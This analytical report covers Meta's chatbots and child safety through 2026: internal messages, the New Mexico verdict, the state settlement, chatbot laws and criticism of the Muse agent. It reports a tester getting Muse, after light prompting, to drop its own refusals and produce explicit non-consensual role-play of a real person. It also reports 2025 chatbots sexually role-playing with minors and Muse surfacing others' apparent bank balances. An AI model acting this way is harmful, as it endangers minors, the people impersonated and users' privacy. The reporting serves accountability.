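A sympathetic reader could conclude that Meta made a serious mistake and corrected it. Meta deleted the rules, retrained its models within weeks and then withdrew a whole product from teenagers worldwide, although nobody had yet forced it to. It continued after press attention faded, with the clinicians' review and the alerts of July 2026. Some of the work may have started before the scandal. The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots* describes a round of testing, finished in August 2025, in which Meta's contractors sent competitors' chatbots more than 45,000 prompts, many in the voice of a child in crisis. A project of that size takes time to prepare, so Meta was probably studying such conversations before Reuters sent its questions.

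The dates suggest that Meta acted under outside pressure. Its own staff had warned about romantic role-play long before April 2025, and its internal tests in June had shown that its safeguards failed easily, but it retrained its chatbots only after Reuters and Common Sense Media published their reports. The film standard and the parental controls came about five weeks after the Federal Trade Commission's orders, and the pause came just before a trial. When Instagram announced alerts in February 2026 for parents whose children repeatedly search for suicide or self-harm terms, Meta was defending itself in two trials over harm to children (Fortune, 2026).

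Between August 2025 and February 2026, Meta rarely went more than a few weeks without bad news about children, so the timing of almost any announcement would have made it look like a response. The August retraining is the clearest case of a real response, because it addressed the subjects that the two reports had just raised. The evidence is weaker for the film standard, which extended a project that Instagram had begun in 2024 and, by Meta's account, took months to prepare.

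Outside pressure seems to explain when Meta acted on its chatbots, and probably why it acted on romance at all, but it does not explain everything Meta did. The pause went further than the parental controls it replaced, and it drove away some of the young users Meta had built the characters to attract. If Meta had cared only about appearances, it could have released the switch it had promised and left the characters on.

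A protection that Meta adopts before anyone has exposed a problem would be better evidence that its habits have changed. Muse's age limit may be an example, because Meta set it at launch, when the product had caused no scandal. But Meta launched Muse less than two weeks after its *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) announced a deal with 51 attorneys general over its treatment of teenagers, so it already had reason not to offer them an untested agent.

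## 2026: court cases, the state settlement and new rules for chatbots

Two weeks before launching Muse, Meta announced the agreement that ended a federal trial in California. Earlier the same month, a judge in New Mexico had ordered the company to pay $567 million in another child safety case. Both cases were about Facebook and Instagram, and neither was originally about AI. A coalition of states brought the federal case in October 2023, according to KIRO 7's *AG Brown vows to hold Meta accountable* (2026). That was within about a month of the launch of Meta's first chatbots. New Mexico sued that December, while the chatbots were still a small test.

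Chatbots became part of the New Mexico case later, first through internal messages the state obtained and then through part of the judge's order. The $17.1 billion Meta may pay under the federal settlement is therefore not a penalty for sexual role-play, although it could easily be mistaken for one after the scandals of 2025.

In October 2026 New Mexico won $25 billion from Meta, the company's largest fine ever, for deceiving users about privacy on Facebook, according to PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026). This third case is easily confused with the child safety case, but it is a separate lawsuit.

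### Internal messages on romance and parental controls

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, obtained Meta's emails and messages through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. Some became public on 26 January 2026, a week before the trial. Horwitz described them the next day in Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026).

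The messages date from early 2024, more than a year before the Wall Street Journal's tests. Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to romantic characters that portrayed minors. Antigone Davis, Meta's global safety head, agreed that staff should push to stop adults from creating them because "it sexualizes minors."

In another message, from February 2024, an employee wrote that Zuckerberg wanted to block "explicit" conversations with at least younger teenagers, and to stop adults from using underage characters for romance. According to the summary of a meeting on 20 February, he also wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to let adults have racier conversations about sex. In March, two employees wrote that he had rejected parental controls for the chatbots, and that staff were working on romance chatbots that users under 18 would be allowed to use. One of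 them said they had pushed hard for a control that would let parents turn generative AI off, but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, thought the approach was unwise. He worried that teenagers might use the companions mainly for sexual interactions, and asked whether Meta wanted its products to be known for that. He also predicted an "inevitable societal backlash", which later occurred.

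New Mexico argued that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", had rejected its safety staff's recommendations and refused to set reasonable limits. Reuters reported that Zuckerberg had approved minors' access to the companions despite the warnings. Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that even the documents the state had selected showed that Zuckerberg had directed that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users.

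Both accounts can be right, because on this evidence Zuckerberg opposed explicit conversations with younger teenagers but accepted romantic chatbots for minors and did not want parents to be able to turn the chatbots off. The phrase "at least younger teens" leaves unclear what he wanted for a 16-year-old.

The filing contains nothing Zuckerberg wrote himself, only colleagues' accounts of his views, and the state chose which messages to file. But the employees were writing to one another at the time and had no obvious reason to misstate what their chief executive had decided. Their messages are therefore better evidence than the anonymous recollections in the press a year later, and the two are consistent on the main point, that he wanted looser limits.

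The messages also make Meta's account of the Content Risk Standards harder to believe. Meta said the passages permitting romantic conversations with children were an error. Yet those passages allowed romance but not explicit sex, which is roughly the position attributed to Zuckerberg in the messages. Reuters' account of the filing does not connect him to the wording of the rules, and staff could have reached the same position independently, though that seems unlikely.

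Meta first announced a parental switch for AI characters in October 2025, 19 months after the employees' exchange. The employees had asked for a broader switch that would let parents turn off generative AI as a whole.

### The verdict in New Mexico

New Mexico tried its case before a jury from 2 February to 24 March 2026, then before a judge alone from 4 to 22 May, according to New Mexico Courts' *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). In its briefing, *State of New Mexico v. Meta*, the state describes its claim as being about Meta's design choices and deceptive statements, "not user content". That framing helped the state get around Section 230, which protects platforms from liability for what users post.

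The jury found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and hidden what it knew about their sexual exploitation on Facebook and Instagram (Collins, 2026, *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review*). It counted 75,000 violations of New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million (PPC Land, *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico*).

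None of those reported findings is about chatbots, so the messages about Zuckerberg remain evidence from one side, and the verdict does not establish who decided what about AI characters in 2024.

In the second trial, Judge Bryan Biedscheid had to decide whether Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance, the legal term for something that harms a whole community. He compared the platforms to factories and the psychological harm to children to pollution. On 6 August he ruled for the state, writing that New Mexico was in a teenage mental health crisis and that Meta's platforms were "a significant contributing cause", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*. Meta must put $567 million into the fund, including $420 million for treating the harm, according to Source NM, a local news site. With the jury's penalty, Meta owes New Mexico $942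 million in this case.

### A court order on chatbots

Biedscheid also ordered Meta to change its products, including its AI chatbots. Meta must prevent children in New Mexico from "engaging in romantic or sexualized interactions" with the chatbots, KSL NewsRadio reported. It must also prevent adults in the state from using the chatbots to simulate or discuss a sexualized interaction with a child.

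The judge's order prohibits both romantic and sexually explicit conversations with teenagers. It goes further than Meta's own defence in April 2025, when the company stressed its ban on sexually explicit conversations and did not mention romantic ones. Meta's current rules for its contractors already contain something close to each half of the order, so complying may not require much new policy. However, Meta cannot change the order at will, as it can its own rules.

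The reported wording refers to Meta's chatbots in general, not only those inside Facebook and Instagram. A child in New Mexico who got into Muse and drew it into a romantic conversation would arguably be covered by the first half. The second half applies to adults, who are Muse's intended users. Meta could argue that Muse is an agent, not a chatbot, although people use it by chatting with it. A better argument would be that the judge found a nuisance on Facebook and Instagram, so his remedies should apply only to those platforms. No court appears to have considered either argument.

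If Meta applies the word "discuss" literally, it could cause problems for an adult who wants to talk about childhood abuse or a parent who asks how to report a teacher. Meta's guidelines for contractors distinguish between discussing abuse and encouraging it, which seems the right distinction for a chatbot to follow here too.

For now the order has little practical force. It applies only in New Mexico and gives Meta no deadline, and the company has said it will appeal, according to PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). Torrez expects the appeal to take "months, if not years". He told reporters he would ask Biedscheid to make Meta pay in the meantime.

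Before the second trial, a Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the state's demands infringed parents' rights and stifled free expression, and that focusing on one company ignored the hundreds of other apps that teenagers use. The last point is reasonable about screen time, because a teenager who reaches a time limit on Instagram can open TikTok, but it is a poor reason to let Meta's own chatbot flirt with a child. The free expression objection is a stronger argument against the chatbot order, at least where the order restricts what adults may discuss.

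### The federal trial in Oakland

The federal trial opened on 18 August 2026 in Oakland, California, before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. Lawyers for California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey presented the case, which 25 other states had joined.

The states' main allegations were that Meta designed Facebook and Instagram to make children and teenagers use them compulsively, misled the public about the risks, and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. The last would violate the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, the law behind Meta's minimum age of 13. It is also the allegation most closely connected to Muse, because it concerns how Meta treats users who are younger than its rules allow.

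The trial lasted little more than a week. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, began testifying late on 25 August and defended Meta's record on child safety, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026). The attorneys general announced the settlement the next day. Zuckerberg had been expected to testify, but the settlement meant he didn't have to.

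The deal covers 47 states, Washington, D.C., and three territories, whose 51 attorneys general make up the coalition. Texas reached a separate agreement with Meta. New Mexico and Florida did not join the deal, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*.

The settlement is a consent judgment, which a court enters as an enforceable order. When the California Attorney General announced it, it was still subject to the court's approval. Gonzalez Rogers has since approved it, according to *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, an analysis from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

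### What Meta agreed to pay

Meta will pay at most $17.1 billion under the settlement. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* cites New Jersey's attorney general as saying the guaranteed minimum is $12.1 billion, so Meta may never pay the other $5 billion or so. Washington State Office of the Attorney General's *AG Brown announces largest Big Tech settlement in history* (2026) calls the settlement the largest state consumer protection settlement outside the tobacco settlements of the 1990s.

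Other sources give different totals. AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) puts the potential cost at about $18 billion by adding the Texas agreement. News From The States reported a payout of about $12.7 billion, which it described as 70 percent of the total. That figure probably includes Texas too, because 70 percent of $17.1 billion is just under $12 billion.

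Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, dismissed the settlement as "peanuts". The $17.1 billion is about a month of Meta's 2025 revenue, which was $201 billion. The four states presenting the case had asked for roughly $200 billion in penalties, and Meta settled claims from nearly the whole country for less than a tenth of that.

The settlement does not establish that Meta broke the law, because the trial ended before the jury could reach a verdict. Companies usually settle such cases without admitting wrongdoing, and Meta (2026) described the agreement as "building on our longstanding efforts to empower parents and support teens". In New Mexico's case, by contrast, a jury and a judge both ruled against the company.

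### New limits on Facebook and Instagram

Teenagers will generally get two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, and no access between midnight and 6 a.m., according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Only a parent can lift the two-hour limit. Meta will also limit notifications during school hours and at night, offer a non-personalized feed, and strengthen its age checks. Most of the changes must stay in place for at least ten years. Meta agreed to tighten the time limits further only if TikTok and YouTube adopt comparable ones.

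The New Mexico order is looser on time and stricter on AI:

| | New Mexico order | Settlement with 51 attorneys general |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit for users under 18 | 90 hours a month | Two hours a day |
| Rules for chatbots | No romantic or sexualized interactions with children | None announced |
| Age checks | Meta must improve them | Meta must strengthen them |
| Status | Meta says it will appeal | Approved by the court |

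### Whether the settlement covers Muse

The announced terms do not cover Muse, Meta AI or AI characters. The attorneys general and Meta described reforms to Facebook and Instagram, none of which restricts what a chatbot may say to a minor. Muse was not yet on sale when the parties signed.

The settlement could still affect the chatbots indirectly. Teenagers use Meta AI inside Instagram, so blocking the app at midnight should also end their conversations with the chatbot there. The block would not necessarily apply to WhatsApp or the separate Meta AI app, so a teenager could switch to either one and talk to the chatbot at two in the morning.

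The stronger age checks may matter more for Muse. If they show that an Instagram user who gave an adult birth date is really 15, Meta could use that to keep her out of its adults-only agent too. Whether it does depends on how it shares such findings between its products. Meta can presumably share them with the agent, since it can give the agent access to a user's Instagram account.

The settlement also allows further cases. It closes the states' claims under consumer protection and children's privacy law, except for claims from state investigations into products and practices that Colorado's attorney general listed in a letter of 25 August. PPC Land reported that the judgment refers to this letter without attaching it. The list may or may not include the states' inquiries into chatbots. Montana's later investigation of Muse concerns a product that Meta launched after the settlement.

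The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American group that campaigns on privacy, noted in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) that thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts also continue. It said more would be needed to deal with the data practices behind the harm.

So teenagers now have stronger legal protection on their Instagram feeds than in their conversations with Meta AI. The measures Meta introduced for its chatbots after August 2025 are still voluntary outside New Mexico. Meta could let teenagers use AI characters again without breaching the settlement's announced terms.

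### State laws on companion chatbots

In early November 2026, nearly every state attorney general called on Congress to go further. A federal law could apply to every chatbot a child might use, while a settlement binds only the company that signs it.

In October, Washington and a bipartisan group of other states filed a notice in the bankruptcy of Character.AI, a Meta competitor whose chatbots Texas had investigated alongside Meta's. They raised concerns about harm to children and the handling of sensitive information, and asked for protections in any sale of the business, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General's *AG Brown seeks consumer protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*.

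Some states already have laws on companion chatbots. California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. People harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

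SB 243 is much less strict than the New Mexico order and would not have prevented most of what Meta's leaked rules allowed. Its rule on sexual content for minors covers only images and statements that directly tell a minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. A chatbot could play a 14-year-old's boyfriend in a romantic scene without nudity and still comply.

The law's definition of a companion chatbot could well cover Muse. It applies to systems that give human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. Muse remembers its users and has a name, a face and a voice that they choose. Neither the company's description of the product nor a minimum age of 18 determines whether it meets the definition. Meta could point to an exemption for bots that serve only purposes such as customer service, productivity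 or technical assistance, but Muse's personality may make it hard to show that it serves only those purposes.

Even if SB 243 applies to Muse, its protections for minors have the same weakness as Meta's own, because they depend on Meta knowing that a user is a minor. A 15-year-old whose account lists an adult birthday would be covered by the suicide procedure but not by the reminders or the rules on sexual content, unless Meta had learned her real age.

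New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, avoids that problem because its duties apply to users of every age. Companies must look for signs of suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and regularly remind them that they are not talking to a person. But the law defines AI companions more narrowly than California's does, as systems that remember the user, keep up a dialogue about personal matters and ask emotional questions without prompting. Muse has a memory and makes unprompted suggestions, but a suggestion to cancel a subscription is unlikely to count as an emotional question. Whether the law covers Muse would depend on how Muse behaves in long conversations.

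### The GUARD Act

The GUARD Act, which Senator Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would change more for Muse than any other federal proposal. It would ban companies from offering AI companions to minors and make it a crime to provide chatbots that solicit sexual conduct from minors, with fines of up to $100,000.

As introduced, the bill defines an AI companion by whether the company designed it to encourage simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. Meta would say that it built Muse to run errands, and a court would have to decide what the avatar and the chosen voice are for. Siegler's argument that the avatar simply makes it easier to hand over tasks would help Meta.

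Meta might win that argument and still have to change Muse, because the bill also requires companies to verify the age of everyone with an account on an AI chatbot, whether or not it is a companion. Typing in a date of birth would not be enough. This requirement would address the case of the 15-year-old whose account lists her as an adult more clearly than any other measure adopted or proposed in these cases. The drawback is that adults would have to prove their age to use an ordinary assistant.

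The Senate Judiciary Committee voted unanimously in April 2026 to advance the bill to the full Senate, but it still had to pass both chambers. If it has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again.

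## September to December 2026: the Muse warnings and their link to the earlier record

Muse launched on 8 September 2026, and the first criticism, about privacy, came within two weeks. By 24 September some commentators had complained that it looked like a toy, and in October adult performers objected to its sexual conversations. TechRadar published its warning about children on 13 November, after weeks of argument about Muse that was mostly over other issues.

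### Privacy complaints in the first weeks

Muse can make phone calls for its users. On 22 September Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta Muse uses human staff for some functions*, relayed a 404 Media report that Meta staff were handling some of those calls. Someone who asks Muse to call a clinic may therefore be sharing a medical problem with a Meta employee. Two days later ABC News reported that some experts were worried about privacy because of the features Meta was advertising, a concern that would remain even if Muse worked exactly as promised.

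Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote on 2 October that many people suspected Muse was another way for Meta to gather as much personal data as possible. She also warned in *Meta's Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, published by EPIC, that the word "agent" can wrongly suggest the software has a duty to act in its user's interest.

The next warnings concerned people who do not use Muse. Hutchinson (2026), citing WIRED, reported in *Meta's Muse AI collects private user data* that security researchers had found that the app extracted information about users' personal contacts. A day later, Krištopaitytė (2026) warned in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* that data from Meta's 3.9 billion users could feed the agent's memory of friends, relatives and contacts.

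That worry applies to children even if they never open the app. A mother who has Muse book her son's dental appointment and answer emails from his school gives it his name, his school and some information about his health. Meta's age limit controls who may hold an account but does not stop the agent from receiving information about a user's children.

### The toy comparison becomes a complaint

Unlike most reviewers who compared Muse Charm to a Tamagotchi in September, Dellinger (2026) meant the comparison critically. In *Don't Believe His Lies*, written for Gizmodo the day after Zuckerberg unveiled the device, he argued that an agent that mostly buys things is useful only to people with money to spare, whereas almost anyone might play with a cute animated pet. He called the Charm a "Trojan horse" that would get people used to carrying an AI that listens all the time, as Meta's smart glasses,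 with more than nine million pairs sold, had already got them used to cameras.

Dellinger wrote about everyone's data, and only half a sentence concerned children. He described the Charm as "kid-friendly in its design" and added that plenty of adults would probably use it too. He also compared the mascot, Jolly, to a Labubu, a furry collectible doll.

Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, had spent days posting jokes about Jolly, some of which Dellinger found "entirely too horny". A company trying to attract ten-year-olds would be unlikely to promote a character with such jokes, so they are weak evidence that Meta did not design Jolly as bait for children. But they do not make Jolly less appealing to a child who sees it on a parent's phone.

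On the same day, The White Hatter, a group that teaches online safety to schools and parents, published *Meta's New AI "Muse Charm"* (2026), a warning focused on young people. The group asked what happens when teenagers carry an AI everywhere instead of opening it on a phone. It raised concerns about privacy, emotional attachment and whether young people are developmentally ready for such a device. It called the Charm a glimpse of portable AI companions, although Meta sells it as a way to delegate errands.

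### The 404 Media report of 12 November

Complaints about sexual conversation came from adults. In a WIRED article of 18 October, several sex workers said it was unfair that Meta let Muse talk about sex with adults while penalising human performers on its platforms for much less. One of them, who performs as Vanniall, then tested Muse with some helpers. Cole (2026) published the results on 12 November in *'No One Is Like This:' Muse Sexts While Roleplaying as Real People*.

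Some of Vanniall's fans had told her that they used chatbots to practise talking to her. She posed as such a fan and asked Muse what Vanniall was like. It summarised her public profile, including her complaint about Muse, and then agreed to play her in a friendly meeting at a convention.

Next she told Muse that the character should never say no. Muse would not do that with a real person but would create a "fictional" version of her, which Cole describes as indistinguishable from the original. When Vanniall suggested it could research what she would agree to, Muse refused again: "Her work boundaries aren't personal consent to this roleplay."

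Those are good answers, but Muse did not follow them. After what Cole calls light prompting, it produced an explicit role-play in which the character accepted and escalated every advance. Vanniall had based the scene partly on a real convention, where a drunk fan gripped her and tried to pull her away. She was testing whether Muse would stop such a scene, and it encouraged the fan.

Vanniall was deliberately testing Muse's limits, so her results do not show how often ordinary users get such replies. Her test also involved no minor and nobody posing as one, so it cannot show how Muse would respond to a user who said she was 14. Because Meta allows Muse to have sexual conversations with adults, a 15-year-old whose account lists her as an adult, and who does not mention her age, could presumably get the same replies.

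In 2025, the attorneys general feared that adults would practise grooming on childlike characters. Her fans' remarks also suggest that some people do rehearse with chatbots, though in this case with an adult persona.

### The TechRadar warning of 13 November

TechRadar published its article the next day. AI experts and campaigners for children's digital safety told its reporter, Chiara Castro, that Muse and the forthcoming Charm create "severe risks for children and teenagers". TechRadar attributed the concern to a cuddly, disarming design combined with always-on microphones and ambient recording, which captures whatever people nearby say. Castro wrote that Meta brands Muse as a productivity assistant for adults, but that it looks more like a customisable toy.

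TechRadar asked in its headline whether Muse was a "surveillance trap" and ran the article in its privacy and security section. The main fear was therefore that Muse would listen to children, whereas the complaints of 2025 were about what chatbots said to them.

The term "always-on" may overstate what the finished device does. *Muse Charm launches in the US* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that users summon Muse by pressing a button with a fingerprint reader, which suggests that the device need not listen constantly for a command. But it must still keep its microphone on throughout a meeting to take notes, and the owner's button press gives other people in the room, including any children, little indication that the microphone is on.

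No case of a child harmed by Muse appears to have become public by the time of the article, so "severe" was a forecast based on Muse's design. Such forecasts are useful before a product goes on sale, when the company can still change it easily.

### Reports from inside Meta

Five days later, Meta's own employees gave the privacy critics much better evidence. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) described internal posts in which staff said their own copies of Muse had sent them messages about product orders they had not placed, career advice they had not sought and a childcare request they had not made.

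One employee was using Muse to check the weather and tides for fishing when it gave him the balances of two bank accounts, about $2,723 and $5,900. He had never discussed banking with it and feared that the accounts belonged to someone else.

Muse reminded another employee to answer her sister on Signal, a messaging service whose end-to-end encryption lets only the sender and recipient read a message. She called this an "extreme privacy violation". A colleague discovered that Muse had permission to read push notifications by default on Android phones. An app with that permission does not need to break the encryption, because the phone has already decrypted the message to display it.

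The bank balances are harder to explain because Muse may have either leaked them or made them up. Staff worried that it was mixing up different people's conversations, which would be a serious leak. But Reuters also reported that Muse had made up information about purchases, and a language model can invent a bank balance just as easily. If the balances were invented, nobody's finances had leaked. The childcare message may also have been invented, but if it was real, details of one family's child may have reached a stranger.

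### Montana's investigation

On 23 November Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, announced that he was leading a multi-state investigation of Muse. According to MadRobot, he was responding to reports that Muse built profiles of its users and might have shown people each other's personal details, including bank balances. He called the allegations "troubling". His office will look at whether Meta broke Montana's consumer protection laws by failing to keep the product safe and secure.

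The office sent Meta a civil investigative demand, which an attorney general can use to formally request documents before deciding whether to sue. The office wants all documents on how Meta uses Muse users' data and on any profile or page that Muse creates "for every person in the user's life". It also wants documents on minors' use of Muse and on how well its age verification works. Meta has 30 days to respond, so the deadline falls shortly before Christmas. Knudsen's announcement did not name the other states.

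The documents about minors could answer questions that outsiders have only been able to guess at, such as how many minors use Muse. 96.7 KISS FM's *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy* gives estimates of about 14 million downloads and 11.2 million accounts. If, for illustration, one account in a hundred belonged to someone under 18, 112,000 minors would be using a product for adults. Meta may know the real share, or at least how many accounts its software has flagged as possibly belonging to teenagers. Meta could also explain whether Muse checks age in any way beyond reading the birthday on an existing Meta account.

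The public may have to wait for the answers, because companies send them to the attorney general's office and the documents might become public only if the states sue, as happened with Meta's internal messages in New Mexico. Knudsen could also find the age checks adequate and pursue only the privacy complaints that prompted his investigation.

### Repeated complaints and new ones

Some criticism of Muse repeats what people said about Meta's chatbots in 2025, but the evidence is often of a different kind. The table compares the two sets of criticism.

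| Complaint | Meta's chatbots in 2025 | Muse in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual conversation | Explicit role-play with accounts registered to minors | Explicit role-play with an adult tester |
| Imitation of real people | Flirtatious chatbots posing as celebrities | Role-play as Vanniall without limits on consent |
| Emotional attachment | Companion-like characters open to teenagers | A customisable character that users can carry |
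| Weak age checks | Chatbots continued after users gave a child's age | Montana has asked for evidence that the checks work |
| Ambient recording | Not a feature of the chatbots | Microphones near children who are not users |
| Access to accounts and messages | Not a feature of the chatbots | Reading phone notifications, collecting contacts |
| A wearable device | None | Muse Charm |

The evidence for the repeated complaints is weaker than it was in 2025. Journalists then had transcripts of sexual role-play with supposed children, and later a written rule that permitted romance. For Muse there is one published test with an adult, a general worry about attachment and an unanswered request for documents about age checks. The evidence for the complaint about imitating real people is closer to that of 2025. In August 2025 Reuters found celebrity chatbots making sexual advances, and Muse did much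 the same while playing Vanniall, even after explaining why it should not.

The new complaints concern Muse's access to its users' personal information. A chatbot in an app can misuse only what its user types and what the company already knows, but an agent like Muse can also reach email, contacts and notifications. The staff posts are therefore more useful than the 2025 scandals for judging the access complaint, and they come from people who were using Muse.

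A wearable that records other people is new for Meta's chatbots, but the company has already faced objections to recording with its AI glasses. Hutchinson wrote that many businesses have banned the glasses over fears of secret recording, and that the British parliament was about to ban smart glasses and other wearable devices that can record. A rule worded like that would presumably keep the Charm out too.

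### Who connects Muse to the 2025 scandals

A critic citing the 2025 record against Muse would be the most direct evidence that it shaped the warnings, but such statements are hard to find. Dellinger's long list of Meta's offences includes the harm its feeds did to children, its privacy violations and its alleged profits from fraudulent advertisements, but not sexual role-play with minors or the leaked rules. Schroeder started from data collection, Vanniall from a double standard about sex, and Knudsen from profiling and exposed personal details.

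Journalists included some history in their coverage. Castro wrote that Meta's latest products were "triggering familiar red flags", which could refer to the chatbots, to privacy or to both. When she summarized the warning, she gave the toy-like design and the recording as its reasons. The campaigners she interviewed may well have had the 2025 scandals in mind, since few people who work on children's online safety could have missed them. 96.7 KISS FM mentioned that Knudsen had secured a settlement with Meta three months earlier, but that case was about Facebook and Instagram.

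Other links are inferences. The reports behind Knudsen's investigation were about adults' data, but he also asked about minors and age verification. Those questions more likely came from the settlement than from the chatbot scandals. Montana took part in the settlement, which requires stronger age checks, but did not sign the letter that 44 attorneys general sent to AI companies after the leaked rules came out. Alternatively, Knudsen's office may ask such questions of every company that sells an adults-only product.

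Meta's critics have argued from its past before. In its May 2025 letter to Zuckerberg, Fairplay (2025) wrote that the danger from the chatbots was "not an aberration" but another example of Meta putting profit ahead of young users. The attorneys general made a similar argument that August in a letter published by their national association (NAAG, 2025). They recalled the harm that social media had done to children and wrote, "All of this has happened before, but it cannot happen again." Since these critics used Facebook's record to judge the chatbots in 2025, they would probably use the chatbots' record to judge Muse in 2026. That is a guess, not something they have said about Muse.

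### Other explanations for the warnings

At least until November, the criticism had more to do with Meta's privacy history than with its chatbots. Two months before launching the agent, Meta had caused a row with Muse Image, a separate image generator. Users could tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person in a generated picture, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). People had to opt out if they did not want Meta to use their faces. Meta withdrew the feature after three days, following objections from users and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, according to the law firm CMS's *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026).

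The default permission to read Android notifications similarly gave Meta's software access that people did not remember granting. Muse Image also had a weakness already seen in the chatbots. It was limited to adults' accounts, so a teenager who had registered with an adult birthday could presumably have ended up in a stranger's pictures.

The settlement is another possible explanation. Colorado's attorney general announced "sweeping child-safety reforms" less than two weeks before Muse went on sale (*Attorney General Weiser announces historic settlement with Meta Platforms*, 2026), so Meta's treatment of children was already in the news. About a week before TechRadar's article, nearly every state attorney general then asked Congress for stronger protections (Law360, *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*). These events help explain why a state would ask about minors,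 but not why critics thought Muse looked like a toy, since that criticism wouldn't apply to Facebook.

The toy complaint has a simpler explanation in the product's design, and child safety groups had been making the same objection to other companies' products for a year. In November 2025 Fairplay urged people not to give children AI toys, including soft toys, dolls and robots with chatbots inside (Veltman, 2025, *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn*). In a risk assessment the following January, Common Sense Media (2026) criticised such toys for being designed to create emotional attachment and for collecting a great deal of data. It advised against them for children of five and under and urged caution up to the age of 12. In its poll, 22 percent of parents wanted an AI toy to be a companion for their child, and 56 percent said they did not.

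Attachment and data collection are close to what TechRadar's campaigners feared from Muse. A cuddly device with a microphone would probably have drawn a warning whichever company made it, especially in November, when people choose presents. The comparison is imperfect because Common Sense Media was judging products made for young children, while Meta sells the Charm to adults.

Companies without Meta's history can also receive severe warnings. On 7 October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute, which publishes on Common Sense Media's website, rated OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens an "Unacceptable Risk", the same rating Common Sense Media had given Meta AI in 2025. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that, in tests using more than 4,000 prompts, the chatbot refused explicit sexual role-play, but parents received no alerts when testers talked openly about suicidal thoughts,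 self-harm or disordered eating.

Muse's design and Meta's privacy history seem to explain most of the criticism of Muse. The chatbot scandals probably made campaigners quicker to use a word like "severe" and editors quicker to print it. But if the scandals had been the main cause of the criticism, someone would probably have repeated the test that started them, by posing as a teenager and asking Muse for a role-play. Nobody appears to have published such a test by early December.

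### Whether the earlier record applies to Muse

Meta's best argument against judging Muse by the company's earlier record is that Muse and the Charm are for adults, whereas the most damaging transcripts of 2025 came from chatbots that Meta had deliberately opened to 13-year-olds. When Meta announced the settlement, it called a safe experience for teenagers on its platforms an "absolute imperative". Keeping teenagers out of an untested agent is consistent with that statement.

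Critics can reply that a child can get around the age limit by entering a false adult birthday. Meta AI would treat the same child as an adult too, but Muse would let her do more. An adult account on Meta AI gives a 15-year-old access to romantic role-play, while on Muse she would also have software that can make purchases, fill in forms and contact people for her, and she would be the one approving the purchases.

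Muse may appeal to far fewer children than Instagram does. Most 12-year-olds don't need to order groceries or cancel subscriptions, and a $299 keychain is an expensive present. The toy-like design matters to the argument because it gives children a reason to want a product whose main functions are of little use to them.

Some teenagers who got into Muse would probably use it for company, as some adults do, although Meta could also say that Muse is a different kind of product. Meta pitches the Charm for booking appointments, filling grocery carts and tracking flight prices, and the models that produced the transcripts of 2025 are no longer in use. But *Meta's Muse AI Is Winning Over Older Adults. Privacy Experts Are Worried* (Chow, 2026) reports that older Americans have taken up Muse for companionship as well as everyday tasks. Meta's own pitch encourages this a little by promising a Muse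 that "remembers what matters to you".

Vanniall's test weakens the same argument, because it showed that Muse will take part in role-play, the feature that caused most of the trouble in 2025. But the differences between the products do help Meta's case on the newer complaints. Evidence of sexual role-play on Instagram doesn't show whether a keychain will record a child at dinner, so anyone worried about that needs evidence about the keychain.

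Meta's rules have also changed since the leak, so it would be unfair to quote the leaked version as if it still applied. In 2025 Meta said it was "adding more guardrails as an extra precaution", according to PC Gamer's *Meta implements new rules for its AI after disturbing child safety report*, and it has since trained its chatbots to refuse romance with teenagers. But the newer rules protect users whom Meta or the model recognises as minors, and Muse is supposed to have no such users. Meta has not published its current rules, so it is unclear what they require of Muse when someone with an adult account mentions being in ninth grade.

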